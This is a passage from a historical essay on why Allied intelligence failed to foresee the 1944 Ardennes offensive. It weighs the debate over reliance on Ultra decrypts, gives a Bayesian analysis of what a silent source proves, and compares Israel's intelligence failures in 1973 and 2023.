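Strong, at SHAEF, did name the Ardennes. He wrote to Pogue in 1951 that for at least two weeks before the attack he had told the daily staff conference that the new panzer army could go to Russia, counter-attack an Allied breakthrough, or attack through the Ardennes to relieve pressure elsewhere. The third possibility worried Bedell Smith so much that in about the first week of December he sent Strong to warn Bradley in person. Strong and Bradley talked for 45 minutes. Bradley said he knew of the danger and had earmarked divisions to move into the Ardennes if the Germans attacked.

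Smith confirmed the visit but remembered the warning as less definite. He recalled Strong saying that the attack might come either in the Ardennes or east of the Vosges, far to the south, whenever the Germans could count on six days of bad weather. Smith also remembered Bradley answering, "let them come". Both accounts contradict Bradley's later claim that nobody had warned him. The simplest explanation for the differences is that Strong mentioned the Ardennes but Bradley did not take it as a prediction.

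One document from the time supports this reading. On 17 December Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, wrote that SHAEF's intelligence staff had reported the Sixth Panzer Army in reserve but had not indicated that the Germans would use it soon. Pogue adds that an intelligence officer who lists everything the enemy might do will usually include what the enemy then does, and can later say that he forecast it. The commander needs to know which possibility is most likely, and Strong seems not to have told Bradley that.

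Closer to the front, Major General Raymond Barton commanded the 4th Infantry Division, whose intelligence officer had briefed him on the build-up around Bitburg. A division commander could alert his men and rearrange his own units, but he had no power to bring in others. Barton's division held the southern shoulder of the German breakthrough, but this is weak evidence that any precautions helped, because the Germans gave their southern wing few heavy weapons and little bridging equipment. The division opposite Barton, which Cole describes as green and ill-equipped, took 48 hours to build a bridge that could carry 16 tons.

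### The summary of 12 December

Bradley's 12th Army Group headquarters published a much more optimistic summary three days after Koch's briefing and two days after Estimate 37. The staff wrote that it was now certain that "attrition is steadily sapping the strength of German forces". They also described the German defences as thinner and more brittle than they looked on the staff's own maps or to the troops in the line.

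Sibert told Pogue that he had asked Major Ralph Ingersoll, a well-known journalist in peacetime, to make his reports more exciting because nobody was reading them. Ingersoll made the wording less guarded, but he did not invent the opinion. A letter sent over Sibert's signature the day before also described the enemy's position as weak, and Sibert later said that it reflected current intelligence reports. On the day of the attack, Montgomery's headquarters issued an estimate that the enemy "cannot stage major offensive operations". Bradley later admitted that he would have written the same.

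A commander comparing these papers would have found the optimistic ones easier to use. Koch, Dickson and Strong all described a large uncommitted force and several things it might do. The summary of 12 December gave one plain conclusion, that Germany was wearing out, which supported the offensive Bradley already intended to launch.

### The "calculated risk"

After the battle, the commanders mainly defended themselves by saying they had known the Ardennes was weak and had accepted the danger in order to attack elsewhere. They had indeed discussed the risk before the battle. Middleton had pointed it out to his superiors, and Bradley had told Smith in November that he would welcome a counter-attack, because Germans would be easier to kill outside their defences. Smith recalled this on 16 December, so Bradley did not invent it afterwards. Pogue adds that the generals could not have moved troops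 to meet every possible threat without giving up their own offensives.

The calculation still had a large gap, because a commander who deliberately thins his line needs a reserve to send there if he is wrong. SHAEF had been trying since 20 November to assemble a reserve corps, mainly to exploit a success, but had done little more than ask the army groups which divisions they could spare. When the attack came, its only reserve on the Continent was two airborne divisions refitting at Reims after their withdrawal from the Netherlands. Bradley also set a very high standard for changing his mind, writing that only "an unequivocal indication of impending attack in the Ardennes" could have made him give up the winter offensive. He was unlikely ever to receive one, given how carefully the Germans had kept their secret.

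Van Doren notes that before Bradley could blame Ultra in print, he had offered two other explanations, a "calculated gamble" and an "insane opponent". These are hard to reconcile, because if only a madman would have attacked on that scale, Bradley can hardly have allowed for such an attack when he weighed the risk.

Marshall was also sceptical. When he visited the front in October and remarked that it was getting thin, someone told him that the Germans were not coming through there. That person was predicting that no attack would come, rather than accepting the risk of one. When people later said they had hoped the Germans would attack in the Ardennes, Marshall in effect treated this as hindsight. "I don't believe they had in mind wanting what happened," he said, according to Pogue. The generals had probably been willing to face a limited attack there, of the kind they thought Germany could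 still mount, but they had not weighed the risk of an offensive by three armies.

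## What a quiet source does and does not prove

In his 1980 talk, Pogue summarized the theory behind the Allied staffs' explanations: "if an attack was imminent Ultra would have told us". Ultra gave no such warning, so the staffs concluded that no attack was coming. The same reasoning had worked for the US Seventh Army in southern France in August. But its strength depends on how likely the source was to report a real attack, and that likelihood was much lower in December than in August.

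### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose an intelligence officer puts the probability of an attack at p before considering a particular source. Call the detection probability d, meaning the chance that the source would report an attack if the enemy were preparing one. Assume also that the source never gives a false alarm. The source can then be silent for one of two reasons. The enemy may be preparing an attack that the source has missed, which has probability p(1 − d), or there may be no attack to report, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of an attack after silence is the missed attacks as a share of all the silent cases:

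p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any Allied document. If p is 20 per cent, 20 of every 100 such situations end in an attack. If d is 0.9, the source reports 18 of those attacks and misses two. It is silent in those two cases and in the 80 without an attack, so when an officer hears nothing, the chance of an attack is 2 in 82, or 2.4 per cent.

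| Detection probability (d) | Attacks missed, out of 20 | Silent cases, out of 100 | Probability of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 82 | 2.4% |
| 0.1, after an order for radio silence | 18 | 98 | 18.4% |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 10 | 90 | 11.1% |

In every row the officer hears nothing. But if the enemy has ordered radio silence and cut d to 0.1 without the officer knowing, the danger is more than seven times what the officer believes, and the quiet source has hardly reduced it from the original 20 per cent. An officer who cannot tell whether d is high or low should estimate the danger at 11.1 per cent. That is slightly above the midpoint of the other two answers, because a source that hears nothing is a little more likely to be one with a low d.

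In 1944 Ultra reported many of the preparations for the attack but produced no message announcing it. In the formula, "silence" means the absence of that message. The decrypts about preparations belong in p, which they should have raised. A staff that started from a low p and then lowered it further because no announcement had come was using the missing message to cancel out the evidence in those decrypts.

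### When the silence order itself comes to light

The decrypt that revealed the SS formations' radio silence gave the Allies a reason to lower d and so to read less into the lack of a warning. The radio silence was also evidence about German intentions, because armies need it more when they are about to attack.

Suppose an officer would learn of such an order in 80 per cent of cases before an attack and in 20 per cent of cases otherwise. In the same 100 situations, the officer would learn of one in 16 of the 20 with an attack and 16 of the 80 without. Half of these 32 cases end in an attack, so learning of a silence order raises the probability of attack from 20 to 50 per cent. If the source has also reported no attack, and d is only 0.1, the probability falls slightly, to 47 per cent.

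The result depends on how often the enemy goes silent for other reasons, as German commands had done earlier that autumn. If such an order would appear in 60 per cent of cases without an attack, finding one raises the probability of an attack only to 25 per cent. If the enemy silences every unit that moves, the order shows only that something is moving. To use the discovery well, a staff needed a list of earlier silence orders and what had followed each one. An opponent who suspects such a list exists can also order silence when no attack is planned, or can hide the silence itself, as Jodl did in the Eifel.

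### Why a good record can mislead

The Allies trusted Ultra mainly because its reports turned out to be true. That record shows accuracy, which is already built into the formula through the assumption of no false alarms. But d depends on coverage, the share of attacks that the source reports at all, and a source whose reports are always right could still report only one attack in ten.

Even a careful count of past attacks, including the missed ones, would not have settled d for the Ardennes. A weather forecaster's record is a fair guide to the next forecast because the weather does not react to being forecast, but an enemy can discuss routine moves by radio and send the orders for its most important operation by courier. A source might have reported 90 of an enemy's last 100 operations but missed all five that the enemy took real trouble to hide. Its detection rate would be 90 per cent, but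 it would probably be useless against the next carefully hidden operation. The average is most misleading for the operations that matter most, since an enemy hides those most carefully. This can happen even when the enemy does not know about the source, as in the Ardennes, where Hitler's secrecy was meant to guard against traitors.

A staff can do better by asking how news of the particular event would reach it, including whether the order would go by radio, on which network, and whether the codebreakers could read that network's key. Bletchley Park rarely broke the main German army key in the west, and anyone who knew that had reason to set d low for German army orders, even without knowing of any radio silence.

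### Several sources behind one filter

Two quiet sources should reassure an officer more than one, provided they can fail separately. Suppose that patrols, prisoners and aircraft together detect an attack with probability 0.5, and Ultra does so with probability 0.9. Of the 20 attacks, Ultra misses two, and the other sources also miss one of those. Ultra and the other sources are all silent in 81 cases, and an attack follows in one of them, so the probability of an attack falls to 1.2 per cent.

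The German order for radio silence defeated both decryption and traffic analysis, so an officer who counted them as two quiet sources was counting the effect of one order twice. The staffs made their sources still less independent when they used Ultra to screen other reports, as Bradley's headquarters did. If a staff believes prisoners only when Ultra agrees with them, it disregards their warnings whenever Ultra is silent, and the apparent lack of warnings from prisoners adds no information. In that extreme case, with d for Ultra cut to 0.1, an officer who thought he had two independent sources would put the danger at 1.2 per cent when it was 18.4 per cent.

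Pogue had some evidence that this happened. When he began his history in 1946, he had an assistant read the intelligence reports of every unit, from special battalions up to SHAEF, for the period from 1 September to the attack. He was astonished by how good a picture of the build-up prisoners, patrols, aircraft and agents had given. He already knew the outcome, which must have made the picture look clearer. But these ordinary sources had plainly produced signs of the build-up, and the staffs had explained the reports away. Koch avoided this problem at Third Army by keeping Ultra from his order-of-battle section, so he could use its record as an independent check on Ultra.

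### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, before Israel had mobilised most of its reserves. Israeli leaders had been sure they would get at least 48 hours' warning, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). Much of their confidence came from the "special means of collection", battery-powered devices that Israeli soldiers had hidden in Egypt to tap telephone and cable lines. The few people who knew about the devices called them the country's insurance policy, as Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* recounts. Only the head of Military Intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, could order their use.

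This trust dated from May 1973, when Egypt held a large exercise, Israel prepared for war, and the intercepts showed that Egypt was only exercising. Senior officers concluded that the devices would give them two days' notice of a real attack. Because there was no attack in May to detect, the episode was good evidence that the devices would not raise a false alarm but almost no evidence about d.

That summer the Egyptians found some other Israeli equipment. To avoid losing the devices as well, the Israelis began turning them on for only a few hours every few weeks. At the start of October Egypt began another exercise, this time as cover for an attack, and Zeira's subordinates asked him to turn the devices on. Colonel Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department, testified that the situation was unusual and that Israel should make the most of the devices it had, according to The Times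 of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. He had not argued that war was imminent. Zeira refused the request. When Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, asked him on the morning of 5 October whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, Zeira replied that it was "totally quiet".

After the war the cabinet ordered an inquiry into what Israel had known beforehand and how officials had assessed it (Agranat Commission, interim report, 1974). Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, told the commission that he had learned only afterwards that the devices were off. He also told the commander of the listening unit that, because the devices had produced no news of a war, he had concluded that everything must be all right. Israel Galili, a minister close to the prime minister, had been completely certain that they were always on. Golda Meir,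 the prime minister, did not know they were off either, according to Ynetnews' *Golda Meir protocols from Agranat Commission released*. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports that when a member of the commission confronted Zeira with Dayan's account of their exchange, Zeira said that he had answered the question and had not been referring to the devices.

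For a source that is switched off, d is zero, and its silence does not change the probability of attack. The silence that reassured Elazar was therefore no evidence against an attack. His testimony calls for some caution, since he had a strong interest in blaming Zeira, and the commission recommended dismissing both men. But Galili and Meir described the same belief. Zeira testified that he had asked himself what insurance he had in case his analysts were wrong, and that his answer was his access to excellent sources. He felt safer for having the devices even though he knew they were mostly off.

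Participants still disagree about how the devices were used. Zeira maintained that they were on from Thursday night until 11 on Friday morning and that the operator heard nothing of value. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated them, says this was a technical check that ended hours before Zeira spoke to Dayan. The historian Yigal Kipnis sides with Zeira, citing a telegram from that Friday that listed the lines covered and the little they had yielded.

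The other dispute is whether the devices could have given warning even if they had been on all week. Kipnis doubts it, because the Egyptians used hand-delivered paper envelopes to send the order to switch from exercise to attack. The testimony reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* supports him, since officers who did not know a war was coming could not have revealed it on the telephone. But Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, recalls that when the devices finally came on, hours before the war, they confirmed that the Egyptians were preparing for a real attack. By then the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had already sent a warning from an agent.

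Uri Bar-Joseph of Haifa University argues in *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) that the misunderstanding about the devices is the missing explanation for why Israel mobilised late despite having so much information. Kipnis gives more weight to Dayan's belief that Egypt would wait for the outcome of secret diplomacy. The testimony clearly shows that leaders relied on the devices, but it cannot show that they would have mobilised sooner without them.

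The main difference from 1944 is that in 1973 the source's own side had lowered d. An Israeli officer had turned the source off, and his superiors could have found out by asking when it had last been on. In December 1944 Ultra was working normally, but the Germans had changed what there was to intercept, and nobody at SHAEF could have discovered their security measures so easily.

### Israel on 7 October 2023

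Fifty years and a day later, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The evidence about the intelligence failure comes mostly from inquiries that the Israeli army and the Shin Bet security service held into themselves, and from journalists' anonymous sources. The army released only a summary of its findings, as Goldenberg (2025), in *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*, notes. On the third anniversary there was still no state commission, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

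Hamas kept its planning off any channel that Israel could intercept. Brown and Cohen reported for CNN that a small cell had planned the attack for two years over hardwired telephones in the tunnels under Gaza. Its members met in person and avoided computers and mobile phones, according to the version in Egypt Independent. Many outlets carried the story, but its only sources are two unnamed people familiar with intelligence that Israel had given the United States. ThePrint adds that Israeli troops had found a similar wired system that summer in Jenin, in the West Bank. The find should have lowered Israeli estimates of d, although Jenin is far from Gaza and finding wired telephones does not show when anyone plans to attack.

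Hamas may also have known more about Israeli methods than the Germans knew about Ultra. The Jerusalem Post cites reports that Hamas recovered Israeli tapping devices after a raid that went wrong in 2018 and probably decoded them with Iranian help.

Israel had meanwhile reduced its own coverage. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort, according to *How years of Israeli failures on Hamas led to a devastating attack* (Deccan Herald, reprinted from the New York Times). The army's inquiry found that the unit tracked senior leaders and had a deliberate policy of not actively following lower-ranking commanders and fighters (*There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, Ynetnews). *Military Intelligence alert system poorly maintained in lead up to October 7* (The Times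 of Israel) reports that former intelligence officials told Israeli television that a system built to warn of an invasion had been broken most of the time. These officials were anonymous and critical of the unit's commander, whom the army defended.

The army's confidence did not fall as its coverage shrank. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the inquiry described a belief that Military Intelligence "knew everything" and an assumption that Hamas would not start a war without warning. In the formula, the army was assuming a d close to 1. Some of the remaining coverage may also have been shallower than it looked, since a message that is intercepted and transcribed but not understood has not been detected in any useful sense. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Major General Roni Numa, who is investigating how the army handled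 Hamas's invasion plan, was shocked to learn that some in the units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners.

Israel's intelligence offices also relied largely on one source before the attack of 7 October 2023. After 1973 Israel had strengthened the intelligence staffs of its regional commands and border divisions so that they could challenge headquarters. But *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024) cites an insider who said that by 2023, 98 per cent of the reports reaching Southern Command, which was responsible for Gaza, came from Unit 8200. In the early hours of 7 October the head of Southern Command told the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, that everyone he had consulted thought an attack very unlikely. They were largely judging the same reports, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between independent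 offices would have been.

The Israeli army counted at least five warning signs from that night, among them the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, most of them linked to Hamas's Nukhba commando force. Intelligence officers explained each sign by pointing to similar events that had not led to an attack. They then looked for reassurance in Southern Command's warning model, which rested on the assumption that Nukhba fighters would enter tunnels before a raid and their telephones would disappear from the network. At about 3 a.m. the command learned that the telephones were still connected. The fighters did not yet know about the attack. They received their orders at around 4 a.m. and crossed above ground, carrying their telephones. The check might have detected a small raid through a tunnel, but it could not detect this attack.

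The published accounts of this check are hard to reconcile. Zitun lists fighters disappearing into tunnels among the signs the army missed, and if Unit 8200 was not following ordinary fighters, it is unclear how it could have confirmed that they were keeping to their routine.

The quiet at the border was also reassuring. Hamas had organised riots there on Fridays all summer, but on Friday 6 October so little happened that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report. The same quiet could as easily have led an officer to ask why the riots had stopped.

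In 1944 the secrecy rules on Ultra kept information from the corps, whereas in 2023 secrecy discouraged visible preparations. The SIM cards were one of the few good sources in Gaza and had taken years of work. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) describes how senior officers avoided visible preparations so that Hamas would not discover the source. Halevi did suspect something, and he wrote himself a note not to assume it was nothing and ordered a few quiet reinforcements, some of which never arrived. The army later concluded that it could have raised readiness without exposing its sources. The Agranat Commission had criticised Zeira for this kind of caution in 1973, warning that sources "lose all value" if fear of losing them prevents their use.

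Israel also had a copy of the enemy's plan, which the Allies lacked in 1944. The army had obtained the document, which it called Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. In 2023 a non-commissioned officer attached to the Gaza Division warned that Hamas was rehearsing the plan, but the division's intelligence officer called the scenario "imaginary". *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes Bar-Joseph's view that many people in Military Intelligence gave warnings in 1973, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate made the same mistake. The non-commissioned officer's warning shows that there was some dissent in 2023, but it did not reach Southern Command.

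These officers started with a very low p. Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers crossing at two places, but some 5,000 came. If an officer gives an invasion a probability of 1 per cent and correctly sets d at 0.1, the probability after silence is 0.9 per cent. Adding a sign four times as common before an attack as otherwise, like the silence order in the earlier example, raises it only to about 4 per cent, so the officer could interpret a quiet source correctly and still decide not to act.

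## Whether over-reliance on Ultra caused the surprise

Bradley wrote two memoirs, and secrecy kept Ultra out of the first. In the second, *A General's Life*, which Van Doren quotes at length, he wrote that Allied intelligence officers had trusted Ultra far too much, "to the exclusion of other intelligence sources". He added that the German army needed its radios less by then because it had secure land lines. The staffs had apparently not considered that Germany could prepare an attack in complete radio and telephone silence. Bradley's co-author, Clay Blair, finished the book, which appeared in 1983, two years after Bradley's death, so some of the argument may be Blair's.

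### The case for the claim

Pogue had argued much the same in his 1980 talk, citing the Ardennes as an example of how "undue reliance on intercept material" had made people forget how to use conventional intelligence. He ended by advising his audience of signals analysts to keep up the old skills whenever a new kind of source appeared.

Pogue did not name anyone who had believed that Ultra would warn them of an attack. He probably did not find that belief in the intelligence reports his assistant collated, because many of their readers were not allowed to know about Ultra. He had also explained the surprise in 1954 without knowing about Ultra, attributing it mainly to the staffs' complacency about what Germany could still do.

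Rosengarten provides better evidence because he handled Ultra at First Army and wrote early. Howe dates his report to 21 May 1945, about two weeks after the German surrender and 29 years before Ultra became public. Rosengarten argued that the Allies could have foreseen the offensive. He wrote, in a passage Deming quotes, that some clues from open sources were "not heeded as no clue came from Ultra". This is the nearest thing to direct testimony that a staff with access to Ultra discounted other evidence because Ultra had provided no clues.

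Rosengarten's statement is only one sentence, though, and the passage gives no example. It is also hard to reconcile with the 29 decrypts, or groups of decrypts, that Van Doren found on the German preparations. Rosengarten may not have seen all of these, since Hut 3 sent armies a narrower selection than it sent army groups. He may also have meant that no decrypt gave the place or date of the attack.

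First Army also used some open sources. Dickson's Estimate 37 cited an "extremely intelligent" prisoner whose other statements had proved correct and who said that Germany was gathering everything it could for an all-out counter-offensive. Dickson took this seriously and predicted a counter-offensive, but he was less willing to let ground reports and air reconnaissance of a build-up around Bitburg change his mind about where it would come. Rosengarten's complaint therefore fits First Army's mistake about where Germany would attack better than its view of whether Germany would attack.

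### Van Doren's reply

Van Doren wrote his rebuttal of Bradley for a 2005 conference on command and control. He points out that Bradley blamed the staffs for trusting Ultra too much and also complained that Ultra had dried up. Van Doren treats these as competing excuses, but they fit together, because trusting a source does the most harm when it has stopped covering what matters.

He is right that Ultra as a whole had not dried up, since Hut 3 was still sending commanders 40 to 50 signals a day about the western front. But much of the useful material came from the German air force and railways, and Bletchley Park broke the main army key in the west only three times in November. So Bradley was right about the German army's own messages. An officer reading dozens of signals every day could easily have missed that hardly any came from the army.

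Bletchley's traffic analysts concluded from this, in their 1945 history quoted by siginthistorian, that the intelligence staffs who advised commanders should know about any gaps in radio activity or codebreaking success that might make their information incomplete. The blogger detects some "Not me, guv" here, because the analysts were at the bottom of the organisation and were saying that somebody above them should have spoken up. Even so, they would hardly have made the point if the staffs had routinely received this information. Some of the silence that reassured the staffs may have come from Bletchley failing to read messages it had intercepted, and the staffs had no good way of knowing that.

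Van Doren also shows from the Ultra officers' reports that every headquarters combined Ultra with other sources. He adds that nobody could have worked from Ultra alone, because a decrypt made little sense without its background. This is a good answer to Bradley's phrase "to the exclusion of other intelligence sources", but it does not show that the staffs weighed those sources fairly. Van Doren counts it as good integration that the order-of-battle chief at the 12th Army Group used Ultra to control the intelligence summaries. But this officer left out reports that contradicted Ultra, which is close to what Bradley and Pogue complained about.

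The Ultra officers' reports also describe routine practice, and they all date from late May 1945. Captain George Church, who wrote Third Army's report, had become the army's Ultra officer only in March, so he could not say from his own experience how Patton's staff had used Ultra in December.

### The annex of 17 November

Van Doren's best document is a special annex to the 17 November report by Bradley's intelligence staff. In it, the staff studied an attack that two German mobile divisions, the 9th Panzer and the 15th Panzergrenadier, made on Montgomery's army group on 27 October. The divisions attacked in the Peel Marshes, a low-lying area of canals and ditches between Eindhoven and Venlo in the Netherlands, and advanced five miles in two days on a ten-mile front.

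The staff concluded that the Germans could gather two divisions and up to fifty tanks near the Allied line "without any of our sources becoming aware of it", then come out of the morning fog with less than half an hour's warning. The annex recommended listening posts, aggressive patrols and passing every piece of information quickly to the next headquarters up. Because the Germans had sent two of their best mobile divisions into a swamp, the staff inferred that "the enemy cannot be trusted always to attack according to the 'book'".

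A month later the Germans did the same thing on a far larger scale, again in fog and on poor ground for tanks. The annex is very hard to reconcile with Bradley's claim that a silent attack had not occurred to anyone. Bradley also wrote that everyone in authority expected the enemy to follow the textbook and that he did not know of "a single soul" who thought otherwise, but his own staff had disagreed, at least on 17 November.

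But the annex is only a partial defence against the charge of over-reliance. An officer could accept that two divisions might escape notice and still believe that more than twenty could not, because so many would need trains, fuel and orders that some source would surely report. The annex was also a warning about every source, since patrols, prisoners and aircraft had missed the Peel Marshes attack too. Acting on that warning meant asking what all the sources might be missing in the Ardennes, and there is little sign that the staff did so. In the last three days before the offensive, only one of the seven warning signs that Cole found in VIII Corps reports reached Bradley's headquarters.

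Other papers from November show that the staffs could imagine a German offensive without an Ultra decrypt announcing one. On 12 November First Army called the situation "a race against time" between the German preparations and the coming American attack, and expected Germany to "stake all on an offensive in the west". On 21 November Bradley's staff estimated that the Sixth Panzer Army had perhaps 500 tanks. The staff reasoned that if German infantry and local reserves could stop the American offensive by themselves, the panzer army would be free for a major counter-offensive. They thought the best moment for it would be when the American attacks had spent their force and supplies were running low.

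By early December much of this had happened. By Bradley's figures, the Americans had suffered 64,000 casualties in five weeks, and their offensive had stopped well short of the Rhine with most of the German armoured reserve still uncommitted. By its own reasoning, the staff should have become more worried, but on 12 December it wrote that attrition was sapping German strength. Ultra had revealed no planned attack in either month, so the lack of a warning alone cannot explain why the staff became more confident.

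### Bennett on both sides

Both sides can cite Ralph Bennett, the former Hut 3 duty officer. Van Doren quotes his view that the decrypts gave "ample grounds for questioning the prevailing view" that the Germans would stay quiet until the next big Allied attack. Deming cites the same book for Bennett's judgement that nothing in the decrypts pointed conclusively to the Ardennes. Deming also takes from it his judgement that the Allies had come to rely on Ultra so heavily that they took a lack of evidence from it to mean that no attack was imminent.

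These judgements are compatible. A staff can neglect the hints in Ultra while waiting for a decrypt that reveals the attack. But this is an odd sort of over-reliance, because the staff would have done better to study Ultra more closely. For example, an officer who plotted the German air force's reconnaissance requests on a map would have been relying on Ultra more heavily than one who waited for a decrypted attack order.

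The former GCHQ historian objects sharply that Bennett used only the signals Hut 3 had sent out, and that he had never had to combine Ultra with other intelligence. He thinks Bennett wrote to show that Hut 3 had supplied material which commanders ought to have understood. Bennett saw part of this problem himself. He wrote that Hut 3 could hardly have made large mistakes because it issued no forecasts, and that this made him cautious about criticising commanders who had to forecast.

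F. H. Hinsley's official history of British intelligence is less critical of the staffs, according to the same blogger. Hinsley shows that they had limited material from sources other than Ultra and received some decrypts days late, and that Bletchley never circulated one report he considers important. He still concludes that the Allies should have done better. If other sources were as limited as Hinsley says, the staffs had less choice about relying on Ultra than Bradley and Pogue implied. Pogue, though, was astonished by how much those sources revealed.

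### The inquiry of 28 December

Bletchley Park began to examine its own part in the failure while the battle was still going on. The National Archives lists a review of the Ultra evidence, dated 28 December, under the reference HW 13/45. Another of its catalogue entries, *EWT to C Dec 21 with facsimile pictures*, is for a 27-page unofficial Hut 3 report of the same date on Bletchley's apparent failure to predict the offensive accurately. The two are probably the same report or versions of it.

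Edward Travis, the director of Bletchley Park, evidently regarded the subject of the report as delicate. Hut 3 made only five copies at first, all for him. He seems to have asked for six more, for the head of the Secret Intelligence Service and Bletchley's section heads. On 31 December he sent a copy to Washington for three senior American intelligence officers. He forbade anyone to quote the report to the War Office or the Air Ministry, although the heads of intelligence at both had already received personal copies.

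This inquiry has a great advantage over the memoirs because it examined the decrypts less than two weeks after the attack. The finding about the German air force's move to western airfields, which probably comes from this inquiry, is evidence that Ultra gave at least some clue.

The head of the Secret Intelligence Service found it "a little startling" that the Germans had learned more about the American order of battle from their signals intelligence than the Allies had learned about the German one from Ultra. He was complaining that Ultra had revealed too little, unlike Bradley, who thought his staff had trusted it too much.

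### Who gained from blaming Ultra

Like Bradley, General Mark Clark used Ultra in his own defence. After the Allied landing at Anzio in Italy in January 1944, he did not press the commander on the beachhead to push quickly inland. He later justified this with decrypts showing that German divisions were on their way. Deutsch was unconvinced, because Allied intelligence had predicted the German build-up before the landing and the planners had allowed for it. Reinforcements from outside Italy did not begin getting off their trains around Florence and Pisa until nearly a week after the landing, so Deutsch thought the decrypts might have been an argument for hurrying. He called this use of Ultra an alibi and expected to find Ultra used to excuse other controversial decisions.

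In the Ardennes dispute, Sibert and Bradley used different forms of the alibi. Sibert blamed the source, telling Pogue that his staff had stopped receiving information it used to have. Pogue did not accept this, but he agreed to write nothing worse about Sibert than Bradley had written in his first memoir. Bradley's second memoir blamed the intelligence staffs for trusting the source too much, which cleared Bradley but not Sibert. It also left out that Bradley took part in the daily Ultra briefings, so if his staff relied too heavily on Ultra, they did so in his presence.

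Rosengarten had no public reputation to protect in May 1945, and he was writing for people who already knew the secret. He did have a quarrel with Dickson, and he complained of the discomfort of serving two masters, First Army and the organisation that had sent him there. He told that organisation he hoped he had not let it down. If First Army had ignored good clues, Dickson would have been more to blame than he was. But Rosengarten also admitted that Ultra had provided no clue, which an Ultra officer would not have wanted to report. That makes the sentence more credible than Bradley's version, though it still shows only what one officer at one headquarters thought.

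Pogue had no wartime command or staff decision to defend, and he excuses neither the generals nor their staffs. But he is a weaker source because he had not seen how anyone used Ultra in 1944.

Ultra's defenders had interests as well. Hut 3 and its veterans wanted to show that they had supplied good material, and their memories could be wrong in Bletchley's favour. Webster's colleagues had decided not to tell Hut 3 about the silent radio network for the German armoured divisions, but Peter Calvocoressi's book presents the discovery as valuable intelligence, as though Webster had reported it in time. Van Doren was using the Ardennes to illustrate a theory about how personal relations affect military decisions, and he concluded that personal relations had played the dominant part in the failure.

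### Comparing the headquarters

If heavy use of Ultra caused the surprise, the headquarters that used it most should have made the worst estimates, and those without it should have made better ones. The table compares five headquarters.

| Headquarters | Use of Ultra | View before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12th Army Group | Widest use, with Ultra screening other reports | Attrition was wearing Germany out |
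| Third Army | Daily briefing for Patton, with a separate order-of-battle record from open sources | The Germans were able to attack VIII Corps in strength |
| First Army | Limited use, with no regular written summary until December | A counter-offensive was coming, but north of the Ardennes |
| VIII Corps | None | The Germans wanted the sector to stay quiet |
| 4th Infantry Division | None | A large build-up was under way around Bitburg |

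Commands that used Ultra more did not consistently do worse. Third Army used it heavily and gave the best warning. VIII Corps did not receive it at all and still misread the new German divisions in front of it. Its staff could have gained some confidence from higher headquarters' summaries, which Ultra had shaped. But there was also a simpler reason for the mistake: the Americans themselves were using the sector to rest and train divisions.

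First Army fits Pogue's argument poorly, as he partly recognised. He thought it might have been surprised even with plenty of Ultra, because Dickson had come to dislike any intelligence source outside his own headquarters. Dickson also resisted having agents of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime spy agency, attached to First Army. Deming notes that Charles MacDonald, in his history of the battle, blames Dickson for the whole failure, citing his refusal to accept the OSS and to let Rosengarten brief Hodges. Both complaints are that Dickson used too few outside sources, including Ultra.

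The 4th Infantry Division did not receive Ultra but had its own reports from the front. On 13 December, after hearing about the build-up around Bitburg, Barton sent his intelligence officer to consult Sibert's staff in Luxembourg City. Sibert's headquarters had just described the German army as close to exhaustion, but Barton became more worried after the consultation. Van Doren writes that the officer's report led him to recall his men from rest areas behind the regimental headquarters. On the 15th he planned counter-attacks with his regimental commanders. Van Doren does not report what Sibert's staff told the officer, but it cannot officially have included Ultra.

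SHAEF and the 12th Army Group both had Ultra but disagreed, so access to it did not dictate what either concluded. Van Doren dates Strong's visit to Bradley to 14 December, about a week later than Strong and Smith remembered, and writes that Sibert defended his summary of the 12th during the visit. Whatever the date, Strong was worried enough about the panzer reserve to mention the Ardennes, and Bradley's staff was less worried.

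The most useful comparison is between the 12th Army Group and Third Army, whose commanders were both briefed on Ultra every day. The army group's staff used Ultra to decide which other reports to believe. At Third Army, Koch kept a separate record, so a division that prisoners had identified stayed in it even when no decrypt mentioned the division. This suggests that how a staff combined its sources mattered more than how much it used Ultra.

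Two headquarters are a small sample, however, and they differed in other ways. Patton was about to attack and VIII Corps was on his northern flank, so Koch had good reason to look at that sector. Bradley would have had to weaken his own offensive to reinforce it. Koch also described what the Germans were able to do, whereas Smith told Pogue that the other intelligence chiefs had been "trying to outguess the Germans". Koch might have given the same warning without keeping the two records apart.

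### What the staffs expected Ultra to tell them

The comparison is evidence against the idea that the Allies used Ultra too much. The charge that they misread its silence is more plausible. Rosengarten, Pogue and Bennett all made it in some form, and the staffs had learned to draw conclusions from silence because doing so had worked before. Deutsch notes that Ultra's silence could be as informative as its reports when the Allies were deceiving the Germans. If a deception failed, German headquarters would react, and some of that reaction would probably reach Bletchley. When no such message came, the Allies could be fairly confident that the deception was still working. But silence could not rule out an offensive that Hitler had kept off the air.

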